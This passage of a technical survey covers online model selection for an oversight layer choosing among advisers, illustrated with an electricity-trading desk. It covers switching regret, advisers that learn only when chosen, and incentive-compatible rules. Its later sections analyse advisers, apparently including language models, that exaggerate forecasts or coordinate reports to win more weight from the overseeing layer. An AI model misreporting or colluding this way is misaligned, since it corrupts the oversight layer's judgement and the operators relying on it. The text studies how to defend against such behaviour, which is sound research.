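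EXP3.S, which adds a sharing step to EXP3, has regret of only about √T in the same setting. The difference matters less in practice than it appears from the exponents. With three advisers and the constants in the published proofs, the lower bound on sliding-window UCB's worst-case regret exceeds the upper bound on EXP3.S's regret only after more than two trillion rounds. In Garivier and Moulines' simulations of 10,000 rounds, sliding-window UCB adapted faster than EXP3.S.

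The guarantee for EXP3.S is also weak over short periods. For three systems and 1,000 hours, the regret bound that Garivier and Moulines quote is 470 for one switch and 939 for five. The corresponding bounds for Fixed Share, under full feedback, are 71 and 138. Regret cannot exceed 1,000, so the EXP3.S bound for five switches is almost useless.

### An unknown number of changes

To set the share or the window, the layer needs to know roughly how often the best adviser will change. Under full feedback, other algorithms can do nearly as well without knowing this. Under bandit feedback, whether algorithms can do this depends on whether the losses react to the layer's choices.

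Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove that if the losses react to the layer's choices, no rule can be optimal for every number of switches at once. A rule tuned for a known number of switches, S, can keep its regret roughly proportional to √S, but a rule with the best possible guarantee for one switch can be forced into regret proportional to S. With 100 switches, these factors are 10 and 100. The result holds even if someone tells the layer when each switch occurs, because it still has to find out which adviser is now best.

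In September, Zhang (2026) proved in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* that a single rule can be close to optimal for every S if the losses are fixed in advance. The algorithm starts EXP3.S at a low learning rate. In about half the rounds, chosen at random, it tests whether moving some probability towards one adviser would have reduced the loss over recent stretches of various lengths. Once the measured improvement passes a threshold, the algorithm restarts EXP3.S with the learning rate doubled. It does not need to estimate when the switches happened or how many there were. But the bound contains a factor of (log T)^4, which is about 2,300 for 1,000 rounds, so it gives the desk no useful figure.

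### When the situation looks the same but the right choice differs

The rules so far use only the advisers' past performance. A layer could instead use the situation, and learn to follow A on windy nights and B on still ones. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach when a hidden condition determines the right choice.

Suppose 20% of the desk's hours are cold, still evenings that all look alike. On three quarters of them, A's plan is better by 0.4. On the rest, a gas pipeline is short of capacity, which the desk cannot see, and B's plan is better by 0.4. A rule that depends only on the situation must treat all these evenings the same way. If it always follows A, it loses 0.4 in 5% of all hours, an average loss of 0.02 per hour. Always following B, or mixing the two at random, loses more.

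In general, let p be the share of rounds that are ambiguous in this way, and q the share of those that fall under the rarer condition. For each choice, add its loss under one condition to its loss under the other, and let Δ be the smallest such sum. Each condition holds in at least a fraction q of the ambiguous rounds, so the average regret of such a rule is at least pqΔ per round. Here the bound is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02, or $1,000 an hour for as long as the desk operates. A more capable model with the same information would not lower it.

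The desk can infer the hidden condition from recent results. Suppose the pipeline's status changes ten times a year and the desk always learns which plan was better before the next such evening. If it follows whichever system was right last time, it can be wrong at most 11 times, once at the start and once after each change. Its regret over the year is then at most 11, compared with at least 175 for a rule that looks only at the situation. The proof assumes that each result correctly shows which choice was better. The advantage also depends on the condition lasting for a while, since the last result would be a poor guide if the pipeline's status changed at random every day.

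Kang and colleagues tested the idea on language-model agents whose stored facts go out of date without notice. For each question, the agent could use its stored record or answer without it. One adviser relied on the latest result for the same fact, and the other pooled the last 32 results for all facts. Their selector, RegimeCouncil, followed the first unless the second had done better over the last eight results. The models were GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both well behind today's models. The researchers removed time cues from the prompts so that the models could not tell which facts were current.

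RegimeCouncil beat the better of its two advisers in all 30 test settings, by a median of 7.3 percentage points on the questions where the advisers disagreed. It had little advantage over Fixed Share, which answered 71.7% of all questions correctly, compared with 71.6% for RegimeCouncil. Fixed Share used outdated records harmfully more often, in 746 of 33,792 cases, compared with 707 for RegimeCouncil.

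RegimeCouncil did much worse when results arrived late. With 16 facts and a delay of 96 questions, it fell 24 points behind the better of its advisers on the questions where they disagreed. A variant that used the pooled results whenever the latest result for a fact was missing or inconclusive stayed 6 points ahead.

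## What can be proved when advisers learn only from being chosen

Suppose C's maker retrains it only on hours when the desk followed C's plan. C loses 0.6 an hour until the desk has followed it for 200 hours, and 0.1 an hour after that. A always loses 0.3 an hour and B always loses 0.4. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the desk would lose 976 if it followed only C and 2,628 if it followed only A.

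A desk that tries each system once and then follows the one with the lowest average loss will settle on A and never return to C. Hedge does little better, even if the desk can work out the loss C's plans would have caused. With a learning rate tuned for a year, Hedge follows C in only about 50 hours on average, which is too few for C to improve.

C's recorded loss is 0.6 in every hour, so A is the best adviser by recorded loss. The desk that settled on A has an ordinary regret of only 0.4, all from the two hours it spent trying B and C. Yet it lost about 1,652 (or $83 million) more than it would have by following C from the start.

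### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined a measure that does count this loss. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t if the layer has followed advisers x₁ to x_t so far. Policy regret compares the layer's total loss with what it would have lost by following a single adviser y in every round:

policy regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

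In the second sum, ordinary regret uses f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), the loss from following y now, after the layer's actual past choices. The two measures are equal if losses do not depend on past choices.

Arora and colleagues point out that a layer can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If following A in one hour made every plan fail in the next, a desk that always followed A would have almost no regret even though it lost almost everything.

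They also prove that no rule can keep policy regret low in every case. Suppose the desk picks its first system at random from three. If it picks A, every plan loses 1 in every later round; otherwise, no plan ever loses anything. Over 1,000 rounds, the desk's expected policy regret is 333, but its ordinary regret is 0 because all three plans lose the same amount in each round.

A layer can do better if each choice stops affecting losses after m rounds. It can then follow one adviser for a block of more than m rounds, update its weights once using the block's average loss, and choose again. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each block. If the layer uses EXP3 to choose an adviser for each block, its policy regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for EXP3's ordinary regret. This could help a desk whose large purchases raise prices for a few hours. It does not help with C, because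 C's early lessons can permanently affect its plans.

### An impossibility proof with two advisers

Singla, Hassani and Krause (2018), in *Learning to Interact with Learning Agents*, prove that no layer can guarantee low regret when its advisers learn only from being chosen, even if they use sound learning methods. Adviser 1 has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and chooses between them with Hedge. Adviser 2 always recommends the same action, b. When the layer follows Adviser 1, that adviser sees the losses of both its actions. Otherwise it sees nothing. Scaled to 12,000 rounds, the losses in the proof are:

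| Rounds | Loss of a₁ | Loss of a₂ | Loss of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| 6,001 to 11,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11,001 to 12,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A layer that always follows Adviser 1 loses about 5,500 in total. After 3,000 rounds a₁ has lost 3,000 and a₂ has lost 1,500, so Adviser 1 recommends a₂. The gap closes over the next 3,000 rounds, and the two totals stay equal until round 11,000. After that a₁ has the lower total, and Adviser 1 soon switches to it.

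But a layer that cannot see the future has reason to try Adviser 2. By following Adviser 1 for the first 3,000 rounds, it builds a lead of 30 over b. From round 3,001, it loses 0.015 of that lead each time it follows Adviser 1, so the lead is gone after 2,000 such rounds. In a second possible future, which starts the same way, the layer has no later chance to catch up with b. To keep its regret low there too, it can follow Adviser 1 in only about 2,000 of the second 3,000 rounds. Nor can it build a larger lead another way, because in a third possible future, any layer that often follows b in the first 3,000 rounds does badly.

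Adviser 1 therefore misses about 1,000 rounds in which a₁ lost nothing and a₂ lost 0.5. By its count, a₁ has lost 500 more than a₂, although their actual losses are equal. In the last 1,000 rounds, a₁ gains 0.5 a round on a₂, which closes the gap in Adviser 1's count only at the end. Adviser 1 keeps recommending a₂ throughout, and the layer loses about 5,985 in total. The layer's policy regret is 485. Its ordinary regret is −15, because the recommendations Adviser 1 actually made would have lost 6,000.

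More information would not help the layer. The proof holds even if the layer knows how both advisers learn and sees all three losses in every round, because it cannot pass on what it sees to the advisers.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that average regret will shrink to zero, but the regret that can't be avoided may be small. In this example, a layer that stayed with Adviser 1 until round 6,000 would be 15 behind b in the second future, or about 0.001 a round. This is far less than EXP3's ordinary guarantee allows over the same period.

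### Letting every adviser learn at the same rate

Singla and his co-authors get around this result by letting the layer withhold feedback. Their algorithm, LearnExp, which they renamed LIL in the published version, adds a coin flip to EXP3:

1. Calculate EXP3's probabilities and mix in some uniform exploration, so that each of the N advisers has at least an η/N chance of being chosen.
2. Draw an adviser, follow it, and update the weights as in EXP3.
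3. If p was the probability of choosing that adviser, let it see the result with probability η/(N × p). Otherwise withhold the result, so that the adviser learns nothing from this round.

The chance that an adviser learns in a given round is p × η/(N × p) = η/N, which is the same for every adviser and every round. With three systems and η = 0.3, each system learns in 10% of hours. The desk passes on one in eight of A's results if it follows A 80% of the time, and all of C's if it follows C 10% of the time.

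In the two-adviser example, Adviser 1 would now miss the same share of every period. Its totals for a₁ and a₂ would shrink by the same proportion, so they would still be roughly equal at round 11,000, and a₁ could take the lead.

The drawback is slower learning. When the layer always follows an adviser, the adviser's own regret grows as T^β, where β is 0 for an adviser that never learns and ½ for one that runs Hedge. If a Hedge adviser learns in only a fraction η/N of rounds, its regret rises to about √(NT/η), while exploration adds about ηT to the layer's regret. These two amounts are equal when η = (N/T)^(1/3), and both then grow as T^(2/3). In general, Singla and colleagues prove that the layer's regret grows as T^(1/(2−β)). Their proof requires an adviser's learning to degrade smoothly when it misses rounds at random, which they show is true of a large family of standard algorithms.

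For three systems and a year of hourly decisions, η is about 0.07. Exploration and slow learning each add about 610 to the regret bound, before constants, compared with a total bound of 240 for EXP3 when advisers do not learn. The desk withholds 93% of the results, so each system learns from the results of only about 204 hours. C would learn from its 200th result about a week before the end of the year.

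In simulations with the losses from the proof, EXP3's regret grew in proportion to T, while LearnExp's grew roughly as T^0.62. When the researchers drew the losses at random from fixed distributions, EXP3 did better than LearnExp because withholding results only slowed the advisers' learning. In that test, regret grew most slowly when both advisers saw every result.

A desk that can share results with all three vendors should therefore do so before it considers withholding any. But sharing metered demand and market prices will not be enough if C has to learn from responses to offers made only under its own plans.

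### CORRAL corrects the feedback

In *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) let the layer alter the losses it reports to its advisers. Their algorithm, CORRAL, sends the chosen adviser its actual loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and sends the others a loss of 0. These are the same loss estimates that EXP3 would record.

Suppose the layer in the two-adviser example follows Adviser 1 with probability 2/3 in each round from 3,001 to 6,000. Adviser 1 learns in about 2,000 of those rounds, but a₂'s loss now appears as 0.75 instead of 0.5. Its total for a₂ therefore rises by about 1,500, as it would if Adviser 1 had seen all 3,000 rounds.

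The corrected losses become very large when an adviser's probability p of being chosen is small, and some advisers learn poorly from such losses. CORRAL's guarantee therefore covers only stable advisers. Let R be the adviser's regret when it runs alone, and let ρ be the largest value of 1/p during the run. An adviser is stable with exponent α if the corrected feedback raises its regret to no more than ρ^α × R. Many standard bandit algorithms have an exponent of ½ or less, and rescaling the losses usually achieves an exponent of 1.

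Without a condition like this, no layer can succeed. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with two advisers that each recommend one action in the first round and use its result to decide what to recommend in every later round. The layer can follow only one of them in the first round, so the other has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it never corrects the mistake.

Stability is not enough if the layer uses EXP3, because the probability of following an adviser falls exponentially as its losses build up. If one of three advisers has an estimated loss 100 higher than each of the other two, and the learning rate is 0.1, the layer follows it with a probability of about 0.002%. Under CORRAL, the inverse of the probability grows only linearly with the loss, so the layer would follow the same adviser with a probability of about 8%.

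CORRAL also gives each adviser its own learning rate, and raises it when the adviser's probability of being chosen falls low enough. With three advisers, the first increase comes when that probability drops below one in six, and each later one comes when it has more than halved since the last increase. A higher rate lets an adviser regain probability faster once it starts to do well. In a run of 8,760 rounds, each increase is about 12%, and all the increases together multiply the rate by at most 4.2.

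Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound is

N/η + Tη − ρ/η + ρ^α × R.

The first two terms are the usual regret from choosing among N options. The last is the adviser's own regret, inflated by the corrected feedback. The negative term comes from the rising learning rates. It is large when the layer has been avoiding an adviser that was doing badly, because the layer has by then outperformed that adviser. If α is ½, the last two terms together are at most R²η/4, however large ρ becomes. For an adviser whose own regret is about √T, setting η to 1/√T keeps the whole bound proportional to √T. The best previous bound in this setting was proportional to T^(2/3).

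To choose η, however, the layer needs a good estimate of R. If the adviser's regret is ten times as large as expected, R²η/4 is 100 times as large. The constants in the proof are also large. Even if R is only 94 over a year, they put the bound above 9,000, which is more than the 8,760 that the desk can lose at most. CORRAL is still used as a component of other algorithms. For example, *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret* (2026) applies it to online sparse linear regression.

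### Regret balancing

Regret balancing passes feedback to the chosen adviser unchanged. An adviser's regret is the total amount by which its results, over the turns when it was chosen, fall short of the best achievable. The layer estimates this total for each adviser and follows the one with the lowest. A poor adviser's regret grows quickly, so it waits longer for its next turn, but it is chosen again once the others' totals have risen past its own. Because the totals stay roughly equal, the regret of a layer with N advisers is roughly N times that of its best adviser.

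In early versions, each adviser came with a promised limit on its regret, such as d√n after n turns, and the layer dropped any adviser that broke its promise. Such promises usually come from theory and can be far too loose. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, estimate d from the results instead. Their algorithm D³RB works as follows:

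1. Give every adviser the same small value of d.
2. Follow the adviser with the lowest d√n.
3. Compare its average reward with the highest average among all the advisers. If the shortfall is larger than d/√n plus an allowance for chance, double its d.

A second algorithm, ED²RB, calculates d directly from the shortfall. This example ignores the allowance for chance and assumes the desk uses ED²RB with a minimum d of 1. A has the best average at first, so its score after n turns is √n. C falls short by 0.3 a turn and scores 0.3n, so it gets its 200th turn when the scores reach 60. By then A has had 3,600 turns and B, which falls short by 0.1, has had 600. C finishes learning after about 4,400 hours, or six months, and the desk follows it almost all the time from then on. The desk loses about 1,876 over the year, which is 900 more than if it had followed C from the start but 752 less than if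 it had followed A.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to regret balancing, which assumes a more stable world. In Pacchiano et al.'s setting, a policy has the same expected reward in every round, so an adviser that misses a round can learn the same thing later. In the impossibility proof, a₁'s loss falls from 1 to 0 after round 3,000, and Adviser 1 needs to see how long that lasts. An electricity market that changes with the seasons may be closer to the proof's setting.

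Leaving out constants and logarithms, D³RB's regret is at most dN√T + d²√(NT), where d is the highest value of the best adviser's regret after n turns divided by √n. A slow start therefore makes the bound much worse. After 200 turns, C has lost 100 more than it would have at its later standard, so d is about 100/√200, or 7. The bound for the desk is then about 10,000, which is useless for a year of 8,760 hours. A better algorithm cannot remove the d² in general, because Marinov and Zimmert proved a lower bound proportional to d²√T.

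The layer can also do better than any one of its advisers does on average. Some learning algorithms either find a good solution quickly or get stuck, depending on luck. A layer that runs several copies of such an algorithm can shift its choices to one that found a good solution. If each copy independently gets stuck 30% of the time, four copies all get stuck only 0.8% of the time. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) proves a regret guarantee for D³RB based on this idea.

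Afshar and Pacchiano also compared six selection rules on simulated movement tasks, where the advisers were five reinforcement-learning agents that adjusted their behaviour in steps of different sizes. UCB led early on but then stuck with an agent that had been best at the start. D³RB and ED²RB did better than UCB, EXP3, CORRAL and balancing with promised limits. They ran each test with only three random seeds, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

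### Balancing with a prior

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) uses prior knowledge about how good each action is likely to be. In each round, the layer draws one possible set of average rewards from its current beliefs. It calculates the total regret of each adviser's past actions as if those rewards were the true ones, and follows the adviser with the lowest total. The layer then uses the result to update its beliefs, and the chosen adviser learns from it as usual.

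Suppose the best action in the drawn set earns 0.9. The 50 actions that A has recommended would have earned 0.85 on average, which gives A a total regret of 2.5. C's ten would have earned 0.7 on average, which gives C a total regret of 2. The layer follows C because its total regret is lower. C's regret per turn is higher than A's, but C has had fewer turns.

The bound is dN√T + √(NT), without the d² in the second term. With C's d of 7, it is about 2,100 for the desk, before constants and logarithms. This upper bound does not contradict Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound, because it limits regret averaged over the situations the prior allows, and regret in any one of them may be higher.

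The guarantee requires a correct prior. In tests where the layer's prior was wrong, the layer still recovered if one of its advisers had the right prior, but not if all of their priors were wrong too. Afshar and colleagues also found that sharing every result with all the advisers improved the layer's performance.

The layer needs to estimate the reward of each recommended action. This is easy when the advisers choose repeatedly from a short list, but a desk that receives new plans every hour would need a statistical model that predicts a plan's cost from its features.

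### What the layer must control or know

| Method | What the layer does with the chosen adviser's feedback | What it must know in advance | May conditions change? | Growth of regret if the adviser's own regret grows with √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnExp | Withholds some of it | A limit on β | Yes | T^(2/3) |
| CORRAL | Divides the loss by p, and reports 0 to the other advisers | Roughly how large the adviser's regret is | Yes, if the adviser is stable under them | √T |
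| Balancing with promised limits | Passes it on unchanged | A regret limit for each adviser | No | √T |
| D³RB and ED²RB | Pass it on unchanged | Nothing about the advisers' regret | No | √T |
| Bayesian version | Passes it on unchanged | A correct prior over rewards | No | √T, averaged over the prior |

A layer that cannot control what its advisers learn can use only the last three methods, which work only in settings that change little. The desk would be in this position if C's maker could learn the results of C's plans from public market data.

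Withholding results requires less of an adviser than altering them. With LearnExp, the layer only decides each round whether to withhold the result. It doesn't have to know how the adviser learns, so the adviser could even be a person. CORRAL needs advisers that can learn from altered losses. Singla and his co-authors give the example of a pricing algorithm that learns only whether a customer accepted an offer, which leaves no number to divide. If C's maker cooperated, the desk could tell it the probability p for each hour, and the maker could weight that hour by 1/p when retraining C.

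Singla and his co-authors left open whether a layer that can only withhold feedback could reduce its regret from T^(2/3) to √T when its advisers run algorithms such as Hedge.

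## What can be proved when advisers misreport to gain influence

The guarantees so far compare the layer's performance with that of the recommendations it received. A layer can meet them even if every adviser sent a recommendation worse than its best estimate, which a strategic adviser may do to be followed more often.

Most proofs about this problem concern forecasts of yes-or-no events. Suppose each system reports the probability that demand will pass 500 megawatt-hours in the next hour. The desk sees the report but not the system's belief, and the two may differ. The desk scores reports by squared loss, so a report of 0.70 has a loss of 0.09 if demand passes 500 and 0.49 if it does not.

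### How Hedge rewards exaggeration

Suppose B believes the probability is 0.70. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and any other report p has an expected loss of 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². B would therefore be honest if it wanted a low loss. But B wants a high weight, and Hedge with a learning rate η of 1 multiplies its weight by e^(−loss). The expected multiplier is

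0.7 × e^(−(1 − p)²) + 0.3 × e^(−p²),

which is highest when p is about 0.81.

| B's report | Multiplier if demand passes 500 | Multiplier if it does not | Expected multiplier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.824 | 0.210 |
| 0.81 | 0.965 | 0.519 | 0.831 | 0.222 |

Exaggeration raises B's expected weight even though it also raises B's expected loss. The function e^(−loss) is convex, so losses that vary give a higher average weight than a constant loss equal to their average.

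A lower learning rate makes the curve nearly straight and weakens the incentive to misreport. At 0.094, the rate that suits three advisers and 1,000 hours, B's best report is about 0.708. Over 1,000 such hours, this misreporting would add less than 0.1 to B's total loss, compared with about 12 at a learning rate of 1.

But B's chance of being followed depends on its share of the total weight, which gives it a second reason to misreport. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a rule that multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. Suppose B believes 0.50, while A and C both report 0. If demand passes 500, A and C lose weight, so each unit of B's weight adds more to its share. B therefore gains more from a low loss in that case. With η = 0.5 and equal starting weights, its best report is about 0.53.

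### Proper scoring rules and selfish experts

A loss is a proper scoring rule if an adviser minimises its expected loss by reporting its belief. Squared loss, which forecasters call the Brier score, is proper, but absolute loss, the distance between the report and the outcome, is not. An adviser with belief b that reports p has an expected absolute loss of b + p(1 − 2b), which is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1. For example, an adviser reports 0 if its belief is 0.49 and 1 if its belief is 0.51.

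In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, each adviser wants to maximise its expected weight after the current round, before the layer divides the weights by their total. They prove that a weight-update rule is incentive-compatible in this model exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule. Multiplying by 1 − η × squared loss meets this condition, because the expected multiplier is highest when the expected loss is lowest.

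They also prove that a group of advisers cannot raise its total expected weight by colluding, if each member's expected weight is calculated from that member's own belief. A vendor that owns two systems may still gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose the systems assign an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Whether or not the event happens, their combined squared loss is 0.68 if they report honestly and 0.50 if the vendor makes both report 0.5. Together they are therefore certain to end up with more weight if both report 0.5.

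An oversight layer cannot always choose which loss to minimize. In 2017, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss. A layer that needs a low absolute loss can either update weights by absolute loss and receive exaggerated reports, or update them by a proper rule that measures a different loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that neither approach guarantees that average regret, measured against what the best adviser believed, shrinks to zero.

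For the first approach, suppose A always reports 0 and B always reports 1. An adversary can choose outcomes that make the layer lose at least 0.5 a round on average. Suppose also that in each round the adviser who turns out to be right was certain, while the other's belief was only just on the wrong side of 0.5. The two advisers' beliefs together then lose about 0.5 a round, so the better adviser's beliefs lose at most about 0.25, or about half the layer's loss.

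The second approach fails because a strictly proper rule penalises bold errors more heavily than absolute loss does. Suppose the layer updates weights by squared loss:

1. For 8,000 rounds, A reports 0.5, B reports 0 and C reports 1. The adversary makes B and C right half the time each. All three have an absolute loss of 4,000, but A's squared loss is only 2,000, so A has the highest weight.
2. For the next 1,000 rounds, A reports 1, B reports 0 and C reports 0.5, and the event never happens. B makes no errors, but A's weight stays above B's throughout.

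The layer loses at least 0.5 in every round, or 4,500 in total, while B loses 4,000. In a longer game with the same proportions, regret is still at least one eighteenth of the number of rounds. The theorem covers only rules that multiply each adviser's weight by a function of its report and the outcome, under mild conditions on how advisers respond.

Incentive-compatible rules may perform much better on ordinary data than their proven guarantees. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten advisers that drifted between being well informed and badly informed. After 10,000 rounds, the incentive-compatible rules had lost about 2% more than the best adviser, while the standard rule, which received exaggerated reports, had lost between 15% and 20% more. After 200,000 rounds, the figures were 0.3% and 14%.

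### Treating influence as a stake

Freeman and colleagues assume that an adviser wants to maximise its probability of being chosen in the next round. Their rule borrows from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters bet against one another on the quality of their forecasts. Each adviser stakes a fraction η of its current probability. It wins if its loss is below the average, weighted by the advisers' probabilities, and otherwise it loses part of its stake. If π is an adviser's probability, its next probability is

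π × (1 − η × (its loss − the weighted average loss)).

In the first hour of the earlier loss table, A, B and C lost 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. They started with equal probabilities, so their weighted average loss was 0.367. With η = 0.5, A rises from 33.3% to 36.1%, B falls to 31.1% and C falls to 32.8%. These changes cancel out, so the probabilities still add up to 1 and the layer never has to divide by their total.

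The adviser's own loss also enters the average, with weight π, so its next probability is an amount it cannot influence minus η × π × (1 − π) × its own loss. This is linear in the loss, so the adviser gains no advantage by taking risks. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, an honest report gives the highest expected next probability, whatever the other advisers report.

Over T rounds with N advisers, regret is at most 2√(T ln N), whether measured against the advisers' beliefs or their reports. For three advisers and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 66, compared with 23.4 for Hedge. Both bounds grow at the same rate. Under squared loss, however, a layer that averages forecasts with Hedge's weights has a bound of 2.2, and Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule could achieve a similar bound.

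The researchers tested the wagering rule on two seasons of forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football. Each season had 267 games and about 15,000 participants. In the first season 302 participants forecast every game, and in the second 375 did. The researchers drew ten groups of participants for each group size and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group. The wagering rule had almost the same regret as the standard rule that multiplies weights by 1 − η × loss, and Hedge did better than both.

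All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so no forecaster could respond to the wagering rule. The test therefore measures what a layer gives up by using the rule when reports do not change, but not the benefit of more honest reports.

### When only the chosen adviser reports

Under bandit feedback, the layer hears from one adviser per round. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, give the example of a programme that invites one weather forecaster a day. Each forecaster wants to be invited back.

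Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule to this case by dividing the chosen adviser's loss by its probability of being chosen, as EXP3 does. These estimates can be large enough for a linear update to produce a negative probability, so the layer has to explore more. Their regret bound grows as T^(2/3) and is about 750 for three advisers and 1,000 rounds, which is nearly useless. Zimmert and Marinov report that no choice of settings can improve the rate at which this rule's regret grows.

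They then found incentive-compatible rules whose regret grows roughly as √(TN), as it does for ordinary bandit algorithms. One of them, LB-Prod, does not divide by the probability at all. It works as follows:

1. Draw an adviser according to the current probabilities and observe its loss.
2. Take away a fraction η × loss of its probability.
3. Share out this amount among all the advisers, including the chosen one, in proportion to the squares of their probabilities.

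Suppose the desk follows advisers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and η is 0.1. If the desk follows B and B's loss is 0.5, B gives up 1.5 percentage points of probability, of which A gets 1.0, B gets back 0.4 and C gets 0.2, after rounding. An adviser that the desk follows often gives up probability more often, but it also gets more back when others give it up. On average, an adviser's probability rises whenever its loss is below a weighted average of losses that is the same for all advisers.

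The regret bound for three advisers and 1,000 rounds is about 430. That is far better than 750 but well above EXP3's bound of 81, which assumes that reports do not depend on the selection rule. Another rule, TS-Prod, also has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds when each adviser's losses come from a fixed distribution and one adviser is clearly best.

Zimmert and Marinov's result applies to whole plans as well as probabilities, because their model defines an honest recommendation as the one the adviser expects to have the lowest loss. Advisers then try to minimize the loss exactly as the desk defines it, so the desk's $50,000 limit on that loss leaves them no reason to avoid plans that might waste far more.

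### Following several advisers at once

A desk with many advisers may want to follow a panel of them. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies a layer that picks m of N advisers each round. The layer's result is either the average of the chosen advisers' results or a measure that is high if at least one of them did well. One could use the wagering rule with each possible panel treated as a single adviser, but there are 15,504 possible panels of five from 20 advisers and about 75 million from 100.

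Their first algorithm adds random noise to every adviser's total loss and picks the m advisers with the lowest noisy totals. It works for the average measure but is only approximately incentive-compatible. With suitable noise, an adviser's best report is close to its belief, and it gets closer as the number of rounds grows. For five picks from 20 advisers, the formula allows a gap of up to 16 percentage points over 284 rounds and up to 2.6 points over 8,760 rounds. The commonly used Gaussian noise gives no such guarantee.

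The second algorithm runs m copies of the wagering rule. Each copy picks one adviser and receives credit for what its pick adds to those already on the panel. This makes honest reports exactly optimal for advisers that care about the next round. The algorithm works for both measures, but when the measure is the average, its regret bound is roughly √m times the first algorithm's.

Sadeghi and Fazel compared the two algorithms on the 2022–23 season of the same football contest, picking five forecasters from groups of 20 and 100. The algorithms had similar regret. To imitate misreporting under the first algorithm, the researchers shifted forecasts at random within the range that the theory allows. Real advisers would shift their forecasts in whichever direction helped them, so the test may understate the damage from misreporting.

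### Advisers that plan ahead

The wagering rule is not quite incentive-compatible for an adviser that cares about more than the next hour, such as a vendor with a year's contract. In Freeman and colleagues' counterexample, two advisers start with equal probabilities of being chosen. The first believes 0.7 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2, and the second believes 0.4 and then 0. The first adviser expects to gain probability in round 2 and can gain the most if the two are still level, so it prefers a slightly cautious report in round 1. Reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 raises its chance of being chosen in round 3, but only by about one in a million when η is 0.5. Nobody had shown whether larger gains were possible in other cases.

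Approximate honesty is easier to guarantee. Sadeghi and Fazel describe a 2021 proof by Frongillo and co-authors that, under a standard form of Hedge, an adviser's best reports stay within about 1/√T of its beliefs, even if it plans many rounds ahead. This fits the calculation for B, whose exaggeration nearly disappeared at a low learning rate.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first rules that combine exact incentive compatibility for such advisers with vanishing average regret. An adviser may value being chosen in any future round, or only after the last one. Under full feedback, the layer holds a lottery for each past round:

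1. Draw one adviser at random as the candidate.
2. Give the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4.
3. Follow the adviser with the fewest points over all past rounds, breaking ties at random.
4. Before the next choice, hold all the lotteries again.

An adviser's report in one round affects only that round's lottery. The chance of a penalty point rises linearly with the adviser's loss, so an honest report makes a point least likely, and avoiding a point never hurts the adviser later. Only one adviser can get a point in each round. If each adviser had a separate lottery, the lotteries would all depend on the same outcome, and honesty would no longer always be best.

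This protection raises the regret bound because each lottery uses only one adviser's loss, much as under bandit feedback. The bound is proportional to √(TN) × log T, which is about 380 for three advisers and 1,000 rounds, leaving out the constant. The bandit version picks advisers at random in a fraction (N/T)^(1/3) of rounds, or 14% here, and learns only from those rounds. Its bound, again without the constant, is about 1,000, the most the desk could lose.

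The proof also assumes that each adviser believes the rounds are independent of one another, including the other advisers' reports in those rounds. Electricity demand doesn't fit this assumption well, because a cold evening makes high demand likely for several hours in a row.

| Rule | Feedback | What the adviser wants | Is honesty exactly optimal? | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | Full | To be chosen next round | Yes | √(T ln N) |
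| Zimmert and Marinov | Bandit | To be chosen next round | Yes | √(TN) |
| Sadeghi and Fazel, with noise | Full | To be chosen in any future rounds | Approximately | √(T ln(N/m)) |
| Sadeghi and Fazel, with m copies | Full | To be chosen next round | Yes | √(mT ln N) |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Full | To be chosen in any future rounds | Yes, if rounds seem independent | √(TN) × log T |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Bandit | To be chosen in any future rounds | Yes, if rounds seem independent | T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T |

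### Wagers placed by language models

These rules base influence on track record, but a model may be able to predict that it will do especially well on the current question, perhaps because it has just read a relevant document. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes WALLA, a mechanism that averages language models' forecasts, weighting each by a wager the model submits with it.

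A model that wagers w receives w × (its score − a baseline − c × w). The score comes from a proper scoring rule and is higher for better forecasts. The baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a constant that the layer sets. The model's forecast affects its payoff only through its score, so an honest forecast is best whatever the model wagers and whatever the others do.

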